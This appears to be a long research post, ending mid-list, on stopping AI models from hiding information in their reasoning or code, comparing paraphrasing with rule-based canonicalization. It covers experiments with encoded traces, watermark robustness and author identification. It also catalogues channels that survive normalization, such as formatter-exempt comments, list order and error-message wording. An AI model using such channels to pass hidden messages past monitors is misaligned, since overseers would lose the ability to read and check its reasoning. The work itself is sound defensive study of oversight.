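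To test the measure, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use a code. They trained it on 5,000 traces for each of three kinds of puzzle, with numbers and key terms replaced according to a fixed codebook. As the model learned the code, its scores shifted further from their starting point than those of a control model trained on ordinary traces. A different paraphraser gave similar scores. However, the difference between the two models was clearest early in training and later shrank, most obviously on a puzzle about finding the largest island in a grid. A single check late in training could therefore miss a code that an earlier check would have caught.

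The team designed this code so that its meaning depended on particular words, which also made it an easy target. The measure may not work as well on a subtler code that a model developed by itself.

Researchers also can't tell a code from an unfamiliar style by the score. Liu and colleagues warn that altering the traces of a model trained intensively on one format can therefore produce misleading scores. The R1-Distill models might well score badly, although there is no evidence that their traces contain hidden information.

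A good paraphrasability score also means little if the model didn't need the trace, because a model that knows the answer from the start will give it again after any paraphrase. Liu and colleagues therefore chose puzzles that a small reasoning model solved in only 15–18% of cases without reasoning and in more than 90% with it. They also calculated a second score, necessity, which compares the probability of the answer with and without the trace and must be high for paraphrasability to be informative.

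### The computing cost

Paraphrasing a model's notes while it works requires extra processing. The paraphraser has to read each passage and write a new version of about the same length, and the original model has to read that version before it can continue.

As a rough guide, suppose reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one. If the paraphraser is as expensive as the original model, each token of reasoning costs 1 unit to write, 0.2 for the paraphraser to read, 1 to rewrite and 0.2 for the original model to read back. The total is 2.4 units, compared with 1 unit without paraphrasing. If the paraphraser costs a tenth as much per token, the total is 1 + 0.02 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.32 units.

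A cheap paraphraser therefore adds about a third to the cost, but it may not be capable enough. Roger used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because he found it very hard to get Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, to paraphrase long traces at all.

Processing context can take more computation than the rewriting itself. A paraphraser that sees only the current passage may not have enough information to determine what a symbol stands for or whether an assumption still holds. If it rereads the trace from the start through the current passage each time, a 10,000-token trace in 20 equal passages requires reading 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 105,000 tokens. Storing the results of earlier reading avoids most of this rereading, as long as the earlier text stays the same.

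Paraphrasing also takes time, because the original model can't start its next passage until the paraphraser has finished the current one. A paraphraser that writes at the same speed roughly doubles the wait. The total time also depends on how much the model writes, which paraphrasing can change. Judging by von Recum and colleagues' results, the trace could be about half as long for one model and several times as long for another.

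Training on paraphrased traces costs less in the long run because the developer pays for the paraphrasing only once. Roger's 10,000 paraphrases were enough for a test. But the trained model runs without a paraphraser, so nothing removes a signal it develops later.

### Requiring a model to work from paraphrases

A developer could go further and require that a model perform about equally well with its own notes and with paraphrases of them. This would complement the measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), which estimates how long a chain of computation a model can perform without passing through human-readable text. Ordinary written reasoning counts as a break in the chain because the model first learned to use those words by imitating human text, and it still counts if later training makes the wording hard to follow. A developer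 can therefore calculate the measure before training starts, but the measure doesn't change if the model begins to hide information in its wording.

Sheffield and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical system that converts its internal activations into a long block of text after each step, then converts the text back into activations for the next step. The text might look like ordinary language but work as an arbitrary code. They exclude such a system because of how its developer trained it. A paraphrase test could expose it without any knowledge of the training, because rewording the text should corrupt the activations decoded from it.

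The requirement would also produce both false failures and false passes. Six of the nine models that von Recum and colleagues tested would probably fail, apparently because of the paraphraser's style, while a model that encoded a signal in its choice of content could pass.

Training a model to meet the requirement, with a paraphraser rewriting its notes throughout, might solve the problem of style but could lead the model to hide information in the content instead. Sheffield and colleagues mention theoretical arguments that a narrower channel between steps encourages a model to pack more information into each word, though they are unsure whether these outweigh the opposing arguments. A permanent paraphraser narrows the channel because only what survives rewording gets through. If hidden information helps the model get answers right, training would then favour putting it in the content, where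 further paraphrasing can't remove it.

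## How formatters, renaming tools and normal forms work

A canonicalizer, the program that applies the fixed rules of canonicalization, needs no language model.

### What counts as a canonicalizer

The designer first has to decide which texts count as equivalent. Write x ~ y if the rules treat texts x and y as equivalent. A canonicalizer is a function c with two properties:

1. c(x) ~ x, so the output is equivalent to the input.
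2. If x ~ y, then c(x) = c(y), so equivalent inputs give the same output, character for character.

Applying c a second time therefore changes nothing. By the first property, c(x) is equivalent to x, so by the second they have the same output, which means c(c(x)) = c(x). This is easy to test by running the program twice, and any change on the second run proves that one of the properties fails. Passing the test doesn't prove that both hold, since a program that returns every text unchanged also passes.

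The second property removes hidden signals even if the model knows the rules, because the receiver gets the same text whichever equivalent version the model picked.

The first property protects the meaning only if the rules never treat texts with different meanings as equivalent. Rules that treated all texts as equivalent would let c return a blank page every time, which would remove every signal and all the content. If no two texts counted as equivalent, c would have to return every text unchanged.

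### One function, step by step

This invented Python function calculates the average gap between neighbouring measurements:

```python
def mean_gap(times):
  """Average gap between neighbouring times."""
  total=0
  count=0
  for i in range(1, len(times)):
    gap=times[i]-times[i-1]  # may be negative
    total+=gap
    count+=1
  return (total/count)
```

A canonicalizer could process it in four steps, most of which need only Python's *ast* module.

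First, a parser turns the text into an abstract syntax tree. The last line becomes a "return" node containing a "divide" node, which contains the names `total` and `count`. The tree omits the spacing, the unnecessary parentheses and, by default, all comments.

Second, the program deletes the docstring, the description in triple quotes. This takes a separate step because Python stores a docstring in the tree as an ordinary string. If a function contains nothing else, the program inserts the placeholder `pass`, since Python doesn't allow an empty function.

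Third, it renames the local variables in order of appearance, so `total`, `count`, `i` and `gap` become `v0`, `v1`, `v2` and `v3`. It leaves `mean_gap` and `times` alone because other code may refer to them. It has to make all the replacements at once. If the original had used `v1` for the total and `v0` for the count, changing `v1` to `v0` first would merge the two variables.

Finally, it prints the tree in a fixed layout:

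```python
def mean_gap(times):
    v0 = 0
    v1 = 0
    for v2 in range(1, len(times)):
        v3 = times[v2] - times[v2 - 1]
        v0 += v3
        v1 += 1
    return v0 / v1
```

Parsing a text and printing its tree is enough to make a canonicalizer, if texts count as equivalent when they have the same tree. The printed text has the same tree as the original, so the two are equivalent. It also depends only on the tree, so equivalent texts produce the same output.

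### Why consistent renaming preserves meaning

Programs that differ only in the names of their bound variables are called alpha-equivalent. A bound variable is a placeholder that the code introduces, such as a parameter or a local variable. OpenDSA, an online computer science textbook, gives the example of a function with the parameter `time` that returns 2 + time − y × time. Changing `time` to `t` throughout doesn't affect the result, because either name stands for the number the caller supplies.

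The variable `y` gets its value from outside the function, so renaming it here would disconnect it from that value. Renaming `time` to `y` would also cause an error, because the function would then return 2 + y − y × y, with every y referring to the caller's number. If the caller supplies 3 and the outside value is 5, the original returns −10 and the renamed version returns −4.

A program can also avoid names altogether. De Bruijn indices replace each use of a variable with a number, found by counting outwards from 0 through the enclosing functions to the one that introduced the variable. *Hashing Modulo Alpha-Equivalence* (2021) gives the example of a function that takes x and returns a function that takes y and returns x + y × 7. With indices, the calculation becomes %1 + %0 × 7, whatever names the programmer chose.

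This works for complete programs but not for fragments. Suppose a function of t contains the fragment "take x and return x + t" twice, the second time inside a nested function that takes y. The variable t is %1 in the first fragment and %2 in the second, so identical fragments look different. If the second fragment returned x + y instead, both would be written %0 + %1, although one adds t and the other adds y. *Hashing Modulo Context-Sensitive α-Equivalence* (2024) describes the same two kinds of error.

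Numbering variables in order of appearance has a similar weakness, because `gap` becomes `v3` only if three other variables come before it. An operator should therefore canonicalize a whole program at once rather than each passage as the model writes it.

### Counting the free choices

An idealized count shows how much each step removes. Suppose the programmer who wrote `mean_gap` made three layout choices with two options each (indentation, spaces around operators and parentheses in the last line), picked each of the four local names from its own list of eight, and wrote the loop with either `for` or `while`. If all options are equally likely and the choices are independent, the function can carry 3 bits in its layout, 12 in its names and 1 in its loop. The total is 16 bits, enough for two letters of ordinary text.

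| Free choice | Original | After formatting | After renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layout choices, two options each | 3 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Four names, eight options each | 12 bits | 12 bits | 0 |
| `for` or `while` | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Total | 16 bits | 13 bits | 1 bit |
| Possible versions | 65,536 | 8,192 | 2 |

Formatting alone leaves 13 of the 16 bits, because most of them come from the choice of names. The count excludes the comment and the docstring, which could hold a message of any length if the canonicalizer kept them.

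It also leaves out several choices that all four steps would preserve. The lines `total=0` and `count=0` could come in either order. If `count` came first, it would become `v0`, and the printed function would end with `return v1 / v0`. The two lines that update these variables could also swap places, which adds another bit.

*CODECLEANER* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists more choices of this kind. The toolkit disguises code that a model may have seen in training, so that the code can still serve as a fair test. It can negate a condition and swap the two branches, loop over positions instead of items, and shuffle the methods in a class. A formatter changes none of these choices, so each could hold part of a signal until a canonicalizer has a rule for it.

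Such a rule can be harder to write than it looks. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) describes a tool that rewrites a `for` loop as a `while True` loop that fetches one item at a time. The tool skips the loop if the program redefines `iter`, `next` or `StopIteration`, which the new loop uses.

Applying this rule to `mean_gap` would not remove the last bit. A programmer who chose `while` would probably have written `i = 1`, `while i < len(times)` and `i += 1`, which still looks very different from the tool's version. To merge the two, a canonicalizer would have to verify that nothing else in the loop changes `i` or the length of `times`, and that no later line uses `i`. The second check is needed because, with five measurements, the `for` loop leaves `i` at 4 and the `while` loop leaves it at 5.

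### How a formatter checks its work

A formatter usually changes only the layout and keeps names, comments and docstrings. Black, a widely used Python formatter, parses each file before and after formatting and compares the two syntax trees. If they differ, it reports an error instead of saving the result. Two programs with the same tree behave alike on every input, so this check doesn't depend on the choice of inputs, as testing and fuzzing do.

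Black allows three differences between the trees. It may tidy the spacing in docstrings, add or remove parentheses in `del` statements, and move type comments. Users can skip the check with the `--fast` option.

According to Black's *Change Log*, versions before 24.3.0 could wrongly alter certain unusual f-strings, which are strings with calculations inside them, and the check did not detect the changes. Some releases also deleted comments by mistake, which the tree comparison can't detect because ordinary comments are not in the tree.

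Comparing trees tests only the first property of a canonicalizer, and Black doesn't fully have the second, because it can produce different outputs from code with identical trees. If a short list ends with a comma, as in `[1, 2, 3,]`, Black puts each item on its own line, but it keeps `[1, 2, 3]` on one line, so every such list can carry a bit. Black also keeps single blank lines inside functions. It leaves any code between the comments `# fmt: off` and `# fmt: on` as it is, so a model could protect a signal in its layout by writing those comments.

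An option turns off the special treatment of commas, and printing directly from the tree removes all these signals, along with every comment.

The standard form can differ between tools and versions. Black is guaranteed to leave formatted code unchanged only across releases from the same calendar year. Astral's *Known Deviations from Black* lists many differences between Black and the company's own formatter, Ruff. An operator comparing texts should use one version of one tool for all of them.

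### Standard forms for data

JSON is a common format for structured data, made of named fields and lists. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines a standard form for it, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme. They designed it for digital signatures, which fail if even one space in the signed data changes. A program that follows the scheme removes spaces between elements, sorts the fields by name at every level, and writes each number and special character in one fixed way. For example, `{"unit": "ms", "time": 2.50e-1}` becomes `{"time":0.25,"unit":"ms"}`.

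Sorting matters because the order of the fields can hold information. Seven fields can appear in 7! = 5,040 orders, which is about 12.3 bits. The scheme does not reorder lists, because their order may carry meaning, as in the steps of a recipe. So a list of ten items whose order doesn't matter can still hold about 21.8 bits in its order.

Numbers have to fit the usual 64-bit format, which has about 16 significant digits. Most programs that read JSON into this format silently change 9007199254740993 to 9007199254740992. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing longer numbers as text, which preserves every digit but also arbitrary differences, such as "4.5" versus "4.50".

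### Standard forms for text and formulas

The JSON scheme also leaves characters inside strings unchanged, although Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to each character, can often represent the same visible text in more than one way. The letter é can be a single character or an e followed by a separate accent. The two look the same, so each é could hide one bit of information.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines standard forms that remove differences in how the same text is encoded, such as whether an accented letter is stored as one character or as a letter followed by an accent. The most common form, NFC, uses the single character where one exists and puts multiple accents in a fixed order. It doesn't remove invisible characters such as the zero-width space, and it doesn't merge the Latin letter a with the Cyrillic letter that looks like it. Joining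 two normalized texts can produce one that isn't normalized, for instance if the second begins with an accent, so text has to be normalized after joining.

A stronger form, NFKC, also merges characters that look different but are related. The standard warns against applying it blindly, because in mathematics those differences can carry meaning. NFKC turns x² into x2 and 3¼ into 31⁄4, which reads as thirty-one quarters.

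Even a carefully written standard can define a normal form that changes text again on a second run. The Unicode Consortium's *Public Review Issue #29* (2004) reported that the written definition of NFC was missing the words "or higher". Under that definition, one contrived sequence of Korean letters and accents changed on the first run, and its accents swapped places on the second. Such sequences do not occur in real text, and most software already followed the correct rule. The Consortium fixed the definition in 2005.

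In LaTeX, the typesetting language most mathematicians use, the same formula can be written in several ways. For example, `\le` and `\leq` both print ≤, and `x_1^2` and `x^2_1` print the same symbol. A normalizer can choose one spelling, add the optional braces and remove extra spaces, but it has to interpret the source as LaTeX does. LaTeX prints `x^10` as x¹ followed by 0, so the correct expansion is `x^{1}0`, not `x^{10}`. Authors can also define new commands or change existing ones, so a normalizer has to process the definitions before the formulas.

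MathML is a format for formulas on web pages. Presentation MathML describes how a formula looks, and Content MathML describes its operations. Software can easily remove redundant grouping from Presentation MathML, but converting it to Content MathML requires interpreting the formula. In f(x + 1), for example, f could be a function applied to x + 1 or a number multiplied by x + 1.

None of these rules makes 3 ≤ x and x ≥ 3 the same. A stronger normalizer could, and for some kinds of formula it could make all equivalent expressions identical. For example, any two equal polynomials become identical once a program multiplies out the brackets, combines like terms and sorts them. But in a proof containing the line (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b², this would turn both sides into a² + 2ab + b² and remove the step the reader needed to see.

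### Where apparently safe rules break

Some rules that seem to affect only style can change what a Python program does:

| Rule | Code affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the parameter `width` | A call elsewhere to `area(width=3, height=4)` | The call fails because no parameter has that name |
| Rename the local variable `gap` | `"{gap}".format(**locals())`, which looks up the name as text | The lookup fails |
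| Rename `total`, mistaken for a local variable | A function that declares `global total` | The function tries to add to a variable with no value |
| Delete all comments | A first line that gives the file's character encoding | Python may misread accented letters or reject the file |
| Reorder conditions | `x is not None and x > 0` | The check `x > 0` now runs first and fails if x is `None` |
| Reorder a sum | `1e16 + 1 - 1e16` | The result is 0 in this order, but 1 if the subtraction comes first |

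The last result comes from rounding. Near 10¹⁶, the 64-bit format can represent only every second whole number, so adding 1 has no effect. Swapping the terms of a two-term sum is safe for ordinary numbers, but reordering three or more terms may change the result.

A simple renaming script can easily cause the first and third failures. Python's syntax tree uses one kind of node for most uses of a variable, but it stores the names in `global` statements and keyword arguments as plain strings. A script that changes only those nodes will miss the names stored as strings.

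Established tools make mistakes too. *Bugs in the Shadows* (2025) lists faults that users can trigger in Python refactoring tools. One tool, Rope, let users rename something to a reserved Python word and sometimes renamed a variable without updating the default arguments that used it. Another tool changed library methods that had the same name as the user's own.

Even changing the style of names can cause a clash. *Out of style* (2024) describes a conversion that lowercases variable names and removes underscores, so `maxTime` and `max_time` would both become `maxtime`. The conversion therefore excluded any new name that was a reserved word or already belonged to a variable, method or class. Each exclusion protects the program but keeps the original name and any signal in it.

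Moving a comment can also change its effect. The comment `# noqa` makes a code checker ignore problems on its line. In Astral's example, a list has `first()` and `second()` on separate lines, with `# noqa` after the first. Black joins the lines and puts the comment at the end, so it now hides problems in both calls. The code runs as before, but a reviewer who relies on the checker gets fewer warnings.

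Standard names also remove information that helps readers understand the code, even though the program behaves the same. A reader can't tell from `v3` that a variable holds the gaps between measurements. *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification* (2026) warns that removing descriptive names may impair a model's reasoning about code, and suggests a table that maps each short name to the original. Giving the receiving model this table would defeat the purpose of renaming, because the model would also get any signal in the original names. An operator could give the table only to human reviewers.

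### Why no canonicalizer covers every program

An ideal canonicalizer for code, which would give the same output for any two functionally equivalent programs, cannot exist. Take any program P that needs no input. Let A(n) run P for n steps and return 1 if P has finished by then, and 0 otherwise. Let B(n) always return 0.

A and B are functionally equivalent exactly when P never finishes. The ideal canonicalizer would give them the same output in that case and different outputs otherwise, so comparing the outputs would reveal whether P ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P.

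Every real canonicalizer therefore has to use a narrower definition of equivalence, and for some pairs of programs it can't determine whether they behave alike. Leaving such a pair unchanged may preserve a signal, while merging the two may change what a program does. Designers normally leave them unchanged. The tool in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, for example, swaps the two sides of `a + b` only if it can determine that both have types for which order doesn't matter. Swapping two numbers is harmless, but `"ab" + "c"` and `"c" + "ab"` produce different strings.

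Complete canonicalization is possible for restricted kinds of program, but it can take a lot of computation. For example, a function of k yes-or-no inputs has a standard form that lists its output for every combination of inputs. This list has 2ᵏ rows, which is more than a billion for 30 inputs, and it hides how the function works. An ideal canonicalizer would also hide how a program works, because it would turn all correct sorting programs, fast or slow, into the same text. The reader would learn what the first model had achieved but not how, as with passing on only a theorem and its verdict.

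## Canonicalization compared with free rewording

A practical canonicalizer merges only the programs its rules cover, so its value depends on how much information real code carries outside those rules. Researchers have measured this indirectly, using two stand-ins for a hidden signal: the stylistic habits that show which model wrote a program, and watermarks, which developers embed in code so they can prove its origin later.

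Neither a model's habits nor a watermark is a perfect substitute for a signal that a model developed by itself. Habits don't exist to send a message, so they may be easier to erase than a deliberate signal. A watermark is deliberate, but its designers built it to survive editing, so a signal that a model developed by itself might be more fragile. But that signal might be harder to remove than a watermark if it used only features that the canonicalizer leaves unchanged.

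### Recognizing the author after normalization

In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) normalized 3,084 short Python programs that twelve models wrote for 257 MBPP problems. Their normalizer removed comments, docstrings and type annotations, renamed parameters, local variables and nested functions to `v0`, `v1` and so on, then regenerated each program from its syntax tree. It kept the names of top-level functions and classes because the tests call them. It also kept imported names, built-in names, attributes and all other strings. Four programs did not parse, so it removed only their comments and docstrings.

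The programs became much more alike. For three of the model pairs, 26–33% of the solutions to the same problem became identical, up from at most 2%.

The researchers then tested two ways of identifying who wrote a solution, using the pairs that still differed. Chance accuracy was 50% for both. One used a language model with no special training, which was given two solutions and had to pick either its own or the one by a named model. The other used a simple classifier trained to recognize each author from short runs of characters.

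| Authors | Untrained model, original | Untrained model, normalized | Classifier, original | Classifier, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast | 81.9% | 45.2% | 99.2% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.2% | 57.8% | 100% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.2% | 47.4% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 | 77.3% | 46.5% | 98.8% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 7.8% | 39.2% | 99.2% | 80.4% |
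| Qwen3-Coder-Next and MiMo-V2-Pro | 41.3% | 43.6% | 74.2% | 58.1% |

Normalization brought the untrained models' accuracy close to chance. Ten of the twelve tests the researchers repeated gave results between 44% and 58%, none statistically significant, though the tests could have missed a modest ability to recognize authors. In the other two, the models relied on a difference in length that normalization had not removed.

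The 7.8% in the fifth row also shows that the judge could tell the two styles apart. It swapped the names, apparently because it associated docstrings with Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote docstrings in 98% of its solutions, but Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 257.

The classifier did much better, and it is the more relevant reader because two copies of a model that shared a private code would resemble a trained reader more than an untrained one. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, the guesses of a reader with accuracy p carry 1 − H(p) bits of information about who wrote which solution. Normalization cuts this from 0.91 bits per pair to 0.07 for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, but leaves 0.72 bits for Claude Haiku and GPT-5.

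Even the smaller leak adds up across programs. If the errors are independent, a classifier that is right on 65.4% of pairs will be right about 94% of the time when it takes a majority vote over 25 pairs. An operator who canonicalizes thousands of programs from the same model therefore can't rely on each program leaking only a little information.

GPT-5 remained recognizable partly because it writes longer programs. After normalization, its solutions averaged 10.3 lines, compared with 6.1 to 8.4 for the other four main models. One problem is to check whether all the tuples in a collection have the same length. GPT-5's normalized solution uses eleven lines to fetch the first tuple, handle the error that an empty collection would cause, and compare the remaining tuples one at a time. The same check could be written in one line as `return len({len(t) for t in v0}) <= 1`. The two programs give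 the same answer for any list of tuples, but no formatter or renaming tool would turn one into the other.

Normalization can also preserve text left in a program by accident. In 79 of Codestral's 257 solutions, a marker from the answer format remained as a line of the program. The normalizer apparently kept the line because it is valid Python, and it helped the classifier identify Codestral. A model asked to reword the program would probably have dropped the line.

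Free rewording can add the paraphraser's own style to a text. Barkhordar and Thapa cite earlier work in which paraphrasing did this, although it also made the original author harder to identify. A canonicalizer also has a recognizable style, but it is the same for every text, so a receiver can't learn anything about the original from it.

### Two faults in the normalizer

Barkhordar and Thapa corrected two faults in the normalizer during the study. The first version did not rename nested functions or the parameters of lambdas, which are small unnamed functions. The next version broke imports inside function bodies. After each correction, they repeated the judgments whose code had changed, 309 of 4,111 the first time and 58 of 5,396 the second.

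A canonicalizer should give equivalent programs the same output, and that output should be equivalent to the input. Leaving names unrenamed can violate the first property, so a signal can survive. Breaking an import violates the second.

A tool that renames local names could break an import. When a function contains `import math`, Python treats `math` as a local name, so the tool could change `math.sqrt(x)` to `v1.sqrt(x)` without changing the import. The function would then stop with an error.

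To find missed names, a developer can replace all the local names in a program with random ones, then canonicalize both the original and the renamed version. Any difference between the outputs reveals a name that the tool missed. Running the canonicalizer twice would not help, because it would miss the same name both times. To find broken imports, the developer has to run the program before and after canonicalization, with inputs that reach every import.

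A canonicalization rule that works on one collection of programs can fail on another. Removing type annotations is harmless in most short functions, but Python's dataclasses use annotations to define a record's fields, so removing the annotations would remove the fields too.

### How watermarks survive

A code watermark stores bits in choices that don't affect what a program does. Three recent designs show how well these bits survive different kinds of change.

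*MATRIX* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores a message twice, once in variable names and once in choices between equivalent pieces of code, such as a loop and its one-line form. The watermark counts as present if either copy passes a check. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) spreads a 24-bit identifier over naming styles and eight kinds of structural choice, with extra bits to correct errors. *RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a 4-bit watermark to survive rewriting by language models.

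The table's figures for Choi and colleagues are for programs averaging about 94 lines and 22 variables. Zhang and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen watermarked program higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Change to the program | Nie and colleagues: watermark detected | Choi and colleagues: identifier recovered | Zhang and colleagues: detection score |
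|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 97–100% | 100%, by proof | |
| Renaming some variables | 96–99% | 98% after 8 renames, 16% after 16 | About 0.90 after half |
| Rule-based structural change | 92–98% | 30–97%, depending on the kind | |
| Rewriting by a capable model | 51–54% | 0–1.6% | 0.74 |

Formatting removes almost none of the signal. The renaming figures probably understate what a canonicalizer would remove, because the attacks gave variables new random or natural-looking names, and two of the studies renamed only some variables. A canonicalizer would erase any signal in the local names but leave the copy of the message in the code's structure.

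Rewriting by a model removes much more, but the studies differ on how much, partly because they set different standards for success. Choi and colleagues' detector must recover all 24 bits, so a program can keep part of the identifier and still count as a failure. The weaker model GPT-3.5-turbo left the identifier recoverable in 32.8% of programs, because it often kept some of the original names or structure.

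Choi and colleagues argue that no watermark of this kind can survive a complete rewrite, and they prove it for a rewriter whose output depends only on what the program does. A language model doesn't fully meet that condition, because it reads the original code and may copy parts of its structure. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a program added up certain numbers in a list, and the watermark had put the calculation in a `while` loop. DeepSeek-V4-Flash renamed the variables and changed how the total was updated but kept the loop, and the detector recovered all 4 bits of the watermark.

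Across five rewriting models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Zhang and colleagues recovered 75.3% of individual bits, compared with 50% expected from guessing. If every message is equally likely, at least 4 × (1 − H(0.247)) ≈ 0.8 of the 4 bits therefore survived on average. For rewrites by MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the detector recovered the whole message from 46.4% of watermarked programs and falsely matched 4.6% of unmarked ones.

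These results cover only rewrites that passed the programs' tests. The most drastic rewrites may have failed more often, and excluding them would then make the watermark look more durable. But Choi and colleagues ran their detector on whatever the model returned, so some of the programs that lost the identifier may also have stopped working.

The amount of rewriting matters too. In a test of an early version of RoCoMark, the share of programs that kept the whole message fell from 57% to 31% as the rewriting became more extensive. Anwar and colleagues likewise found that heavier rewording of loan summaries damaged more of the content.

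### Why structural signals outlast formatting

Black rejects nearly all changes to the syntax tree, so almost any signal that a receiver can read from the tree survives formatting. Choi and colleagues prove that their watermark survives changes to spacing and comments, because the detector reads every bit from the tree.

The check that makes a formatter safe also prevents it from removing structural signals. Removing one changes the tree, so a tool that does this can't rely on comparing trees to show that the program still behaves the same. It needs either a rule that is correct for every program it applies to or a separate test of behaviour.

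Renaming changes the labels in a program's syntax tree but not its shape, so choices such as the method and the use of helper functions remain. A longer program offers more of these choices, so it can carry the same embedded identifier several times. In Choi and colleagues' longest programs, which averaged 463 lines, the embedded identifier survived 32 renames in every program that had enough variables. It survived 8 renames in only 1.6% of their shortest programs, which averaged 42 lines, though these also used fewer error-correcting bits than the mid-sized ones.

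A program can also hide information in the wording of quoted text, such as error messages. For example, the message "empty list" could be replaced with "no items given". With eight possible wordings for each of three error messages, a program can hide 9 bits. A canonicalizer has to keep the messages because they are part of the program's output and other software may look for them. A paraphraser could reword them, but only if the operator accepts the change in behaviour.

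### How well each method preserves behaviour

Rule-based changes seem to break programs far less often than model rewriting does. In Barkhordar and Thapa's final results, normalization did not change the test outcome of any solution by the five main models. Nie and colleagues' watermark also works by rule-based changes. Adding it lowered the share of programs passing their tests from 68.01% to 67.87% on APPS and did not change it on HumanEval or MBPP. Zhang and colleagues report that over 99.7% of working programs still passed after they added their own watermark.

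By comparison, about 21% of the model rewrites in Dristi and Dwyer's study failed ordinary tests. Those models were older, and the rule-based tools had an easier task because they left most of each program's structure alone. But these reasons alone do not easily explain a hundredfold difference.

The figures for rule-based tools are probably somewhat optimistic because they come from tests, which can miss altered behaviour. Fuzzing a normalizer would give a better estimate.

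Choi and colleagues checked fidelity only by confirming that all 1,750 watermarked programs still parsed, which can't establish that they behave the same. One of the paper's supposedly equivalent pairs, `x = x + y` and `x += y`, parses in either form but is equivalent only for some values. Both forms do the same thing for numbers. For a list, the first creates a new list, while the second extends the existing one and so changes the contents of any other variable that refers to it.

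A faulty rule is easier to correct than a faulty paraphraser. A rule that mishandles lists does so the same way every time, so the developer can reproduce the failure, fix the rule and find every program it affected. Barkhordar and Thapa could do this. A paraphraser may mishandle a program once in fifty attempts and then handle it correctly. But a faulty rule can damage every program with the same feature before anyone notices, whereas a paraphraser's errors are more scattered.

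### Effects on the next reader

Canonicalized code may be harder to understand even when it runs correctly. No study seems to have compared how well models work with fully canonicalized code and with freely reworded code, but two have measured the effect of smaller changes.

In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) asked nine models to predict the output of short Python programs. They made one change at a time, such as replacing a name with a random string of letters, and confirmed that each changed program still passed its checks. The table shows, for three of the models, the share of 479 programming-contest solutions whose output the model predicted correctly.

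| Version of the program | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 100% | 50.5% |
| One name changed | 98.5% | 68.1% | 54.7% |
| Comparison reversed, as in `b > a` for `a < b` | 81.0% | 76.0% | 44.1% |
| `if` and `else` branches swapped | 78.3% | 71.4% | 33.2% |
| `for` loop changed to `while` | 72.4% | 55.3% | 37.8% |
| Last steps of a loop written out separately | 29.0% | 29.6% | 15.4% |

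Renaming raised the scores of eight of the nine models, but this isn't evidence that random names help. Each program had up to two renamed versions, and a model apparently got credit if it answered either one correctly, which gave it an extra chance. Only Gemini 3's score fell, and that loss seems to be real, since GPT-5.2 scored 98.5% on the same set of renamed programs.

The paper concludes from the structural results that even the best models are fragile, with scores falling by up to 70 points. Some of the drop is probably an artefact, because programs with no loop to change may have been counted as failures. In the last row, the scores of all nine models fell to between 24% and 33% of their original values, although the models differed greatly in ability. This would be expected if only about 30% of the programs had a suitable loop and the models handled those almost as well as before.

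GPT-5.2 gave correct predictions for 72.4% of the programs after the change from `for` to `while`, so at least that share had a suitable loop. Gemini 3 predicted every original program correctly but only 55.3% after the change, so at least 17 points of its loss came from programs with a suitable loop.

The renaming result is moderately reassuring for canonicalizers, although changing one name is a much smaller disturbance than replacing every local name with `v0`, `v1` and so on. People may find these generic names harder than models do. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska cite a 2019 study in which shorter names made code slower to understand. Free rewording can keep descriptive names, but it is more likely to change the structure.

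In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) had eight models write tests for Java and Python programs, then write new tests after changes that did not affect the programs' behaviour. The pass rate fell from 100% to 78.9%, and branch coverage fell from 76.1% to 69.2%. The average pass rate after these changes ranged from 55.9% for the worst model to 90.9% for the best.

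The 100% results from how the researchers chose the programs. They kept a program only if every test the model wrote for it passed. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to try 2,155 Python programs to find 100 that met this condition, a success rate of under 5%. If it had written tests for the same 100 unchanged programs again, some would probably have failed. Attributing the whole 21-point drop to the changes therefore requires a comparison with repeated attempts on the unchanged code.

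The changes also differ from canonicalization because seven of the nine kinds added something a canonicalizer doesn't, either useless, such as an empty loop or an unused parameter, or misleading, such as a false comment or variable name. The result is a better guide to careless free rewording, which can give a variable a plausible but wrong name. The 78.9% is an average over all nine kinds, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from names and how much from structure.

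Removing stylistic differences from code can also reduce a model's bias towards its own work. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged unlabelled solutions, it preferred its own to DeepSeek-V3's in 75.2% of cases, while a neutral judge preferred Claude's in 63.4%. On normalized code the figures were 47.8% and 48.9%, so Barkhordar and Thapa found no remaining sign of self-preference. Much of the original preference was for documented code, regardless of which model wrote it. Normalization could also help a monitor that reviews code from a copy of itself, although the monitor would lose any useful information in the documentation.

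### Combining the two methods

Most technical text mixes prose with exact content, so an operator doesn't have to choose one method for everything. A combined procedure could work as follows:

1. Separate the exact parts (code, formulas, numbers with their units, and formal statements) from the prose, and put a numbered placeholder where each one was.
2. Canonicalize each exact part with the rules for its type. Copy it unchanged if no safe rule exists.
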